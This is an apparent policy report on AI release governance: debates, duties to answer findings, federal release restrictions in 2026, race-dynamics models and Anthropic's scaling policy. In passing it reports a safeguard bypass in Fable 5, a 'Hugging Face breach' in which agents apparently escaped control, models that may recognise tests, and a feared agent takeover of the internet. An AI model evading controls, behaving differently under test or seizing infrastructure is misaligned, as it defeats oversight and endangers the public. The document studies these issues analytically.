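In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applied to the Department of Energy's Climate Working Group, but he denied a preliminary injunction because the group's actions had not caused irreparable injury (Mealey's, *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA*, 2025). The government later stopped contesting the claim, and Young ordered it to hand over the group's records (E&E News, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). On 30 January 2026 he declared that the department had broken the law (Bloomberg Government, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*, 2026). The violations concerned how the department set up and ran the group, so they do not settle whether the group's claims about the climate were correct.

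In Kantrowitz's design, the five scientists could have served as advocates. Other experts would have questioned them in public, and judges with no stake in climate science would have written the findings. The Energy Department instead let one side write the report alone, and Zeldin used it as if it were the result of a debate. An AI developer could do the same by commissioning a report from researchers who already think the danger is slight, and a campaign group could commission one from researchers who think catastrophe is almost certain.

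### Designing a debate about AI evidence

Each side in a debate about AI should choose its own advocates, because it knows who can best make its case. Experiments on devil's advocates also suggest that people who hold a view argue it more effectively than people assigned to it. A third party should choose the judges. Many AI specialists have worked for a developer or taken money from a group that campaigns on AI risk, so specialists in statistics, computer security or aviation safety might be more credible judges. They may not know how a model could mislead its testers, but the advocates can explain that and challenge each other's explanations.

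The parties should agree on the exact claims before the debate and, if a test is still to come, before they see its results. A claim about a model should name its version, the tools it could use and the disputed failure rate. This stops a developer from answering a weaker version of the criticism and a critic from moving to a new complaint when the first one fails. A precisely defined claim can still leave out something important. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results objected that the focus on extinction was misleading because other extremely bad outcomes from AI seemed much more likely.

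The organisers also have to decide what the debate should produce. An audience vote records who was more persuasive, which is of little use to a regulator. A list of the facts both sides accept would be more useful, because an AI developer that had agreed to them in public would find it awkward to deny them later. But it could still ignore the list, whereas in France the developer of a large project has to reply after a public debate.

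Giving each side equal time in a debate can misrepresent how expert opinion is divided. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the average was 16.2%. The questions were not identical, but 5% is well above the 0.12% of the institute's sceptics and well below the 20% of its concerned group, so a debate between those two groups would leave out the typical researcher. The survey is three years old, and opinion may have shifted. In climate science, where most specialists agree, equal time would mislead an audience even more.

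Organisers could publish a current survey of specialists alongside the debate, so the audience knows how many hold each view. The survey should be anonymous and include the developers' staff, since the reactor-cooling hearings showed that an organisation's experts may doubt the position it defends.

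## Duties to answer findings and powers to stop a release

A developer can publicly accept a finding and still do nothing about it. When the British AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests of GPT-6 Astra's cyberattacks in September 2026, no law required OpenAI to say whether it accepted the results. A company may prefer to say nothing, because a fix costs money immediately and press coverage usually fades within weeks. If a finding isn't addressed to anyone in particular, there may also be no one responsible for acting on it.

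Legislators can require the recipient of a safety finding to answer it by a deadline, or they can give someone else the power to stop the product's release. Duties to answer have a longer record outside AI, and the results are mixed.

### Ninety days to reply

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. Under U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135*, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to each recommendation within 90 days, stating whether he or she will adopt all of it, adopt part of it or refuse. The Secretary must give a timetable for anything adopted and reasons for anything refused. The NTSB publishes the recommendations and replies in a free public database. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary must also explain missed deadlines to Congress every year. The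 Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the reply deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

This duty applies to the government but not to the companies that build and fly aircraft, which also receive NTSB recommendations. Some companies act on them anyway. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in Washington state in 2022, the NTSB asked the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, to change its maintenance instructions. The company did, and the NTSB closed three recommendations in April 2026. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, closing a recommendation usually takes several years.

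In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, so 88% of those 76 were acceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which receives most aviation recommendations, has a worse record. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that over 25 years the NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash. The NTSB also rated the FAA's response unacceptable for about a third of the 187 that were still open.

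These percentages give a revised manual the same weight as a redesigned airspace, although small changes are easier to accept. An investigator could therefore raise the acceptance rate by asking for less. The percentages also reflect the NTSB's opinion of what the recipient did. They don't measure how many accidents were prevented or how often the recipient would have acted without a duty to reply.

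After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the FAA met its duty to respond to the NTSB's recommendations but did not commit to carrying out all of them. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and the Secretary acted on them immediately, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The final report, adopted in January 2026, contained 50 more. In its first reply the FAA said it would evaluate some of these, and promised updates on all of them by 31 May 2027, The Air Current reports. By July the NTSB's chairwoman was complaining that the country was "no closer" to closing many of the gaps (Homendy, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026). Officials must give reasons for refusing a recommendation, but they can promise to study it without either refusing it or committing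 to a change.

### Coroners' reports and French public debates

A coroner in England and Wales who investigates a death and finds a risk of similar deaths must report the risk to whoever could reduce it. The recipient, which can be a hospital, a ministry or a private company, has 56 days to describe what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or to explain why it will do nothing. The Chief Coroner publishes the reports and replies, but a recipient that ignores the deadline faces no fine.

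Many recipients of coroners' reports appear to ignore the duty to reply. For *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (2023), Georgia Richards and colleagues looked for replies to 704 reports on deaths involving medicines. Of the 1,245 replies that coroners should have received, 51% were missing from the judiciary's website. Some replies may not have been published, so the true response rate could be higher. A published reply also doesn't prove that the recipient changed anything. The Chief Coroner has since begun to publish a list of organisations that fail to reply.

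In France, the duty to answer applies before construction. An independent body, the National Commission for Public Debate, organises months of meetings on large projects such as motorways, power stations and waste sites. It then publishes an account of the arguments without taking a side. The developer has three months to publish whether it will go ahead, on what conditions and with what changes.

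After a public debate, developers usually go ahead with their project, often with changes, and seldom drop it. In 2013, protesters disrupted the meetings of a debate on burying nuclear waste at a site in eastern France. After the debate, the waste agency Andra added a pilot phase to its plan. After a debate on its new reactor at Flamanville, by contrast, the electricity company EDF confirmed the project in 2006. Parliament had endorsed building such a reactor before that debate began, so it is doubtful that the debate could have stopped it.

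Counting changed and abandoned projects would also mislead. The developer of EuropaCity, a vast leisure and shopping complex planned near Paris, decided to continue after its public debate in 2016. The government cancelled the project in 2019 after three years of protests, litigation and changing politics, so it is hard to tell how much the debate contributed. A developer might also put a feature into its first plan just to have something to give up later, and the count would include that as a change.

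For AI, the coroners' rule has the advantage of covering private companies, and the French rule requires an answer while the developer can still change its plans. The NTSB's 90-day deadline would be too long. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's leading model for only 75 days, so the company could replace a model before it had to reply about it. A 30-day deadline, as for urgent transport recommendations, would be more useful. The rule should also treat "we will evaluate this" as a refusal unless the company gives a date and says what result would lead it to act.

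### Piper Alpha and the inquiries that nobody followed up

On 6 July 1988 gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and the fire killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a public inquiry that heard evidence for 180 days. It found that the operator, Occidental, had received a warning before the disaster about what a prolonged high-pressure gas fire could do to the platform. Occidental's managers had not acted on the warning because they thought such a fire was too unlikely.

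Cullen made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted all of them. The most important one replaced detailed rules with a safety case, in which each operator had to identify the major hazards on its platform and show that it had controlled them. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator could not operate without a safety case that the regulator had accepted. The government also moved offshore safety out of the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, and gave it to the Health and Safety Executive. American legislators had separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation for a similar reason.

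No fire or explosion on that scale has happened on a British platform since, but such disasters are so rare that this is only weak evidence that the new rules work. The inquiry's effect on what companies had to do is much clearer. Its recommendations named the bodies responsible, and the resulting law gave a regulator the power to keep a platform shut. By contrast, nobody outside the company had to accept Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro before Google could use the model.

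The Piper Alpha inquiry was unusual. Emma Norris and Marcus Shepheard of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, examined 68 public inquiries held since 1990 in *How public inquiries can lead to change* (2017). Parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of them, and Parliament had no routine way to check whether ministers had kept the promises they made when a report came out. Departments may still have acted on the recommendations, but the public often can't tell, and a minister who quietly drops a promise takes little political risk.

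### Who can stop an AI release

The people with the clearest power to stop a release work for the developer or sit on its board. OpenAI's safety committee has the formal power to halt a release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has influence indirectly, through the directors it chooses. Neither body is publicly known to have blocked a model against management's wishes.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the voluntary, single-page White House accord of September 2026 commits its six signatories to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, and outside evaluation. An independent committee is supposed to oversee the internal teams. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies intend the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, and President Trump called the accord morally binding. A company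 that overruled the committee would therefore be breaking its commitment without breaking the law.

Among regulators, the European Commission has the strongest formal power. The AI Act lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Britain's AISI has no such power, so the Commons committee proposed a regulator that would. In the United States, state attorneys general have gone to court, and the federal government has acted without a law written for the purpose.

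### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, accusing them of selling ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding its dangers. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction.

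The request went further than a check before release. It would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party "guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). It would also bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting its safety. As evidence, Uthmeier used statements by Altman and other OpenAI executives that governments needed to help them slow down, and he offered in the motion to "tie them to the mast". He also cited the Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

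OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also said it would work with Florida on industry-wide rules. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* said the decision was up to the judge. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentioned the request without reporting a ruling, and there is no record of one by early December. OpenAI had meanwhile resumed training and released GPT-6.2 Astra.

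Courts grant temporary injunctions to prevent harm that a later judgment couldn't repair, and an escaped agent might cause such harm. But a judge would have reason to hesitate, because much of the lawsuit concerns how OpenAI sold a chatbot to consumers, and a ban on developing models is a very broad remedy for that. The court would also have to decide who could approve a model and by what standard, with no regulator to consult. California's later suit asks for more specific orders, which a judge could more easily supervise.

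The request did produce a public document that OpenAI had to answer, and a judge must eventually rule on it. The federal interventions that summer were much faster but left a far smaller public record.

### The federal interventions of June 2026

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. Participation was voluntary, and officials had not yet written the procedure. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

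The department used export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign countries. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the flaw narrow and said rival models carried the same risk. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the *Wall Street Journal* traced the order to concerns Amazon's chief executive had raised with the White House.

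Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, remained unavailable. A plausible reason is that Mythos 5 was going only to a few vetted users, while Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to everyone. But officials had published no standard that outsiders could use to check this explanation.

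The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released it on 26 June to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that there was no law, process or oversight.

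In August Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The White House had denied this in July, when an official told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The denial doesn't fit the Fable order, which Anthropic had to obey. A request is also hard to refuse when the same government has just shut down a rival's product. ARI's point about unspecified criteria is better established than its claim of "regularly preventing" releases, which is stronger than the public record supports. The known cases are one order and one request, and officials later relaxed both.

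The administration finished its review framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The federal office that tests AI models has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the office had been asked to report informally to the White House (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

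### A secret veto and a public record without one

When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, it described its experiments and their limits so that other researchers could argue about them, but it had no power over the model, which OpenAI was already selling. The Commerce Department's order, by contrast, took a model away from what Anthropic said were hundreds of millions of users, and the public learned the reason from Anthropic, not the department.

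The department's approach had more effect on what people could use, but outsiders cannot correct its mistakes. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. He may be wrong, but the government gave no reasons that he could test. When the reasons are secret, other developers can't learn which faults to fix, and it is hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a national security risk after a dispute over military uses of AI, and Anthropic was suing. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were not simply punishing a critic, though a published reason would have been better evidence.

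A power that covers only releases also can't prevent accidents during a developer's own tests. Officials vetting GPT-5.6 Sol had been deciding which customers could be trusted with it, but the Hugging Face breach about two weeks later came from OpenAI's own tests of Sol and a prototype.

A government could stop a release without most of the secrecy. It could publish the order within days, including the model's name, the standard the model failed and the evidence, and leave out only the method of attack. The company and outside experts could then dispute the decision in time to make a difference.

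### Three proposals for a lawful power

On 10 June, Anthropic proposed a federal power to block AI models, two days before the Commerce Department used such a power against the company. Dario Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should block or reverse a release that fails high safety standards, and that the law must guard against political favouritism.

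The detailed proposal in Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. It addresses four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, ban further releases and, in extreme cases, limit models already in use.

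Anthropic proposes a list of several ways to limit the agency's power. One would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk, and another would make it ask a court for every remedy. Under the first restriction, the evaluator's judgment would matter a great deal. METR concluded in May that part of an Anthropic risk report did not support the report's conclusion, but it accepted that conclusion on other grounds. Under Anthropic's list, a review like that would probably give the agency no reason to intervene.

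OpenAI's blueprint, published about a week earlier, would also make evaluation before release compulsory, but the federal evaluator could not block a release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that a developer could release its model if the evaluator missed its deadline, so the strength of the duty would depend on the evaluator's staffing. The Associated Press reports that the federal testing office has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Such an office would probably miss many deadlines.

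ARI proposes that the government set minimum standards and examine developers itself. If a danger arose that the standards did not cover, named senior officials could issue an emergency order on training, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

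| | What can stop a model | Who decides | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal practice, June 2026 | Officials' concern, with no published standard | Commerce Department or White House | None unless the company sues |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nothing at the evaluation stage | Developer | Liability for severe harm |
| Anthropic's framework | Missing or flawed evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Federal agency | From review on appeal to approval of every remedy |
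| ARI's blueprint | Failure to meet conditions in the developer's framework, or an imminent severe threat | Federal regulator; named officials in an emergency | Must extend an emergency order, or it lapses |

The proposals differ most in what happens when the government is slow. Under OpenAI's plan the model goes on sale, and under ARI's the emergency order expires. Both rules protect developers from endless delay, but they also favour release if the government lacks the staff to make its case in time. Under the offshore rule introduced after Piper Alpha, by contrast, an operator had to wait until its safety case was accepted.

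### The case against a veto

Delays hurt developers when products change quickly. A 30-day review would have taken up 40% of the time that GPT-6 Astra spent as OpenAI's leading model. Reviews also tend to get longer. Amodei, who wants a regulator for AI, complains that a new medicine typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he wants drug regulators to move faster.

Officials will also make mistakes, because they usually know less about a model than its developer does. They are likely to err towards delaying releases, because the public blames regulators for disasters they allowed and seldom notices when they hold up a useful product. Independent evaluators and quick appeals would catch some errors, but they would help less when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is when a model may have recognised that it was being tested.

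A regulator may come to serve the companies it oversees, a problem known as capture. Large developers have the expertise to shape the rules and the money to comply with them when smaller rivals can't. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds partly address this concern by exempting small firms. But Khan, writing about OpenAI's plan, describes the audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it begins to compete with the leaders. Secrecy makes the problem worse. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had read the White House's framework while open-source developers had mostly not seen it. Politicians can also capture a regulator and use it to reward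 friends.

A veto can also remove AI systems that make people safer. Allied governments were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical computer systems when the June order cut off their access. While it lasted, the order may have left those computer systems easier to attack, which was the danger officials wanted to reduce.

These objections are strongest against a broad power to ban a model for everyone. The partial return of Mythos 5, which restored access for defenders but not the general public, suggests a less drastic measure. Selective access works only while the developer controls who can use the model. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, any veto has to come before release, when there is the least evidence about the model.

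## Competing firms compared with a single state

A company that withdraws a product after finding evidence against it may lose customers to a rival selling a similar one within weeks, a risk a government does not face when it ends its own programme. Much of the experience with hearings and expert reviews comes from government programmes, so it may not fully apply to AI developers.

### When a state reviews its own programme

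In 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents, an effect they called "nuclear winter". Congress then ordered the Secretary of Defense to review the science and evaluate what it meant for nuclear strategy, targeting, weapons purchases, arms control and civil defence.

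The Defense Department's 17-page reply, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), accepted that a nuclear winter was possible but stressed how little anyone knew about the amount of smoke and how long it would stay in the air. It concluded that the evidence supported the Reagan administration's existing policies of deterring war, developing missile defences and negotiating arms reductions.

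Critics thought the department had summarised the science and avoided the harder part of the assignment. The report did not analyse in detail Sagan's proposal that each side cut its arsenal below the level that could set off a nuclear winter, which would have meant giving up most of its warheads. Congress asked for more work, but no clear change in American nuclear policy followed. American warhead numbers fell steeply only as the Cold War ended, and that decline had many other causes. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had influenced him, so the science may have had more effect in Moscow than the compulsory report had in Washington.

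The American supersonic transport programme ended differently. In the 1960s the government began paying most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner. In 1969 a White House panel led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending this support. The White House kept the report secret, but Garwin testified against the aircraft in Congress in 1970. Other critics argued that its sonic boom would keep it off routes over land, that it would be too noisy near airports and that it would never repay its cost. Congress voted to end the funding in March 1971, and Boeing never finished its prototypes.

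Each programme had one budget and ultimately one decision-maker. The supersonic transport needed new money every year, so Congress had a specific request to vote on, and much of the criticism came from people with no stake in the aircraft. Its poor economics might have ended it even without expert criticism, but the experts gave doubtful members of Congress reasons to vote against it. The Defense Department was reviewing its own plans, kept much of the relevant information secret, and could leave the plans unchanged without anyone's approval.

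Supporters of the aircraft argued, as AI developers now do, that foreigners would build it anyway. Britain and France did build Concorde, but only their own national airlines bought it. If Congress had misjudged the foreign competition, the United States would have lost a market for airliners, but its government would have survived. An AI company that falls behind, however, may lose its investors and its best researchers.

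### A race between two firms

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

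A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two firms, e is 1 and μ is 2. If neither firm knows any capabilities, including its own, each has an even chance of winning. Lowering safety from 100% to 99% would raise a firm's chance of winning by about half a percentage point. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it would now face a 1% risk of disaster, offsetting that gain. Neither firm gains by cutting safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

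If each firm knows only its own capability, a weak firm has a reason to take risks because it will probably lose if it is careful. In the model's equilibrium, where neither firm can do better by changing its choice alone, each sets its safety level at half its capability. A firm with the maximum capability of 2 is completely safe, while one with a capability of 1 has a 50% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. The overall risk of disaster is 33%.

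If each firm knows the other's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Suppose it is ahead by 0.3. The other firm could drop all its precautions to catch up, so the leader can guarantee victory only by lowering its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe. The risk of disaster averages 42% over all possible leads.

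The paper's formulas also give the risk for less hostile firms and for a larger number of firms:

| Firms (μ = 2) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two firms, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five firms, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates for OpenAI or Anthropic. Public knowledge is also not always the worst case. With two firms and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each firm knows only its own capability and 67% when both firms' capabilities are public. Still, Armstrong and colleagues identified a problem for anyone designing a hearing, because two companies that learn from testimony that they are nearly level could both become less careful.

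Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled a similar choice between safety and speed for states developing a dangerous military technology. In their model, states that learn about a rival's capability may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or harder if they discover that they are close. It is therefore hard to predict whether publishing capabilities will help, because that depends partly on what the capabilities turn out to be. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

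### Knowing the danger and knowing the rival

Evidence that a technology is dangerous to everyone works differently from evidence about who is ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time and can see what the other does. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

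Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If they slowed to match the pace of safety research, their profits would grow by 10% a year with no risk of disaster. Racing would add ten percentage points of growth, but under the paper's formula it is better for the pair only if the risk of disaster is equivalent to less than about 10% a year. Firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so they would accept a risk the public might find appalling.

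Even when two competing firms would both be better off slowing down, neither may want to go first. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the stable outcome when the risk is low and a slower pace is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Hearings could matter most at these intermediate levels, because credible evidence could make a slower pace possible if it persuades both firms that the danger is greater than they thought. A public hearing lets each firm see that the other has received the same evidence.

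*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, analyses a simpler game with the same feature. Two players who both develop safely each earn 59. An unsafe player earns 121.6 against a safe one, or 68 against another unsafe one, but may lose everything. A safe player facing an unsafe one earns only 5.4. If the risk to an unsafe player is 60%, each player does best by copying the other. Switching to unsafe development against a safe opponent cuts the expected payoff from 59 to about 49, so two safe players stay safe. Against an unsafe opponent, the expected payoff is about 27 for unsafe development and 5.4 for safe development, so two unsafe players stay unsafe. Below a risk of about 52%, safe play is never stable in this version of the game.

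Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. A firm can build a large lead before its rival responds if its progress stays secret until it releases a model. A firm that finds out soon enough can punish its rival for speeding up. Armstrong and colleagues' earlier result about the dangers of information differs because the teams in their model choose their safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does later. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result to Fudenberg and Koh's for firms that would stop only if their rivals did. When these firms can't monitor one another reliably, each waits for the other to give up first.

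Frontier developers release new AI systems every few months, so the model with repeated choices fits them better. But if a developer expects AI to automate AI research and give it a lead that nobody can close, it may treat its next choice as its last, in which case the warning about close races applies.

A single document can reveal both kinds of information. METR said in its November 2026 review that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is evidence of a danger to everyone, but OpenAI can also use it to judge how quickly Anthropic is moving. The people running a hearing could publish everything about how models escaped their controls, since any developer can learn from that, and give precise estimates of each company's progress only to a regulator. Companies that had agreed to slow down, however, would need some of that information about progress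 to trust each other. An outside evaluator could confirm that each company was within the agreed limit without publishing its exact progress.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic now promises to do less unilaterally than it once did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

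The old promise had an escape clause in a footnote, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version of the policy, in 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor bringing on a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its standards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

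Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

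The policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay as needed to do so |
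| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise of delay applies when several companies have highly capable models and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about. Anthropic says in the policy that it would still "strongly consider" a pause in such cases, but it does not commit to one.

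The first two rows also depend on a threshold that Anthropic applies to itself. In August, Anthropic said it had not crossed the threshold, while METR thought it plausible that it had. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. METR's report on four developers could have supplied some of that information, but METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. If every developer adopted the second commitment, they could all comply with their policies whether they all kept strong safeguards or all kept weak ones.

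### The marginal-risk argument

A company makes a marginal-risk argument when it says that its system adds little danger because others pose similar dangers anyway. Anthropic used one in June 2026, when it said publicly that rival models carried the same risk as the flaw officials had found in Fable 5.

Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6%, and it falls to about 7.8% if one company stops. Together the companies account for all of the danger, but each can truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce it by less than two percentage points, and none of them will stop.

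Stopping can also increase the risk from the other four companies, for example if the company's customers and researchers move to them. If this raised the risk from each from 2% to 2.5%, the total would return to 9.6%, and the pause would not have reduced it. If the risk from each rose to only 2.1%, most of the benefit would remain. A company that argues against pausing on these grounds should be able to say how much riskier it expects its rivals to become and why. A hearing is a good place to ask, because the rivals can attend and dispute the answer.

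Anthropic has rules for using the argument. In its risk reports, the company must say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it thinks the added risk is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on the argument to go ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

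These rules make the argument easier to criticise, but they don't set a maximum acceptable risk that holds regardless of what competitors do. The company also makes the comparison itself, and it has a reason to judge its rivals' safety harshly.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first had a rather negative view of Anthropic's new policy, which dropped its commitment to pause. They think this change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with an unacceptable risk. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report in which the company called the risk too high but justified a release would attract less attention. They worried that other companies, many of which had copied Anthropic's earlier framework, would weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

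Williams and Freund became more positive about the new policy after studying it more closely, mainly because they expected the risk reports and a new public list of safety goals to make the company more transparent. The loss of the pause commitment also troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. A company that expects to break a strict promise has a reason to argue that its model falls just below the threshold, so the old policy could have distorted the evidence and still failed to stop a release. Williams and Freund preferred an openly weaker promise with more disclosure. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should do more to get regulation that would solve it.

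Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In June it proposed giving the federal government the power to block models, and in September its chief executive called for a slower pace.

### The September call for a slowdown

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face breach suggested a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could do catastrophic damage. Amodei feared that such a group could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

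The proposal had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that an extra year or two for work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to see what goes wrong.

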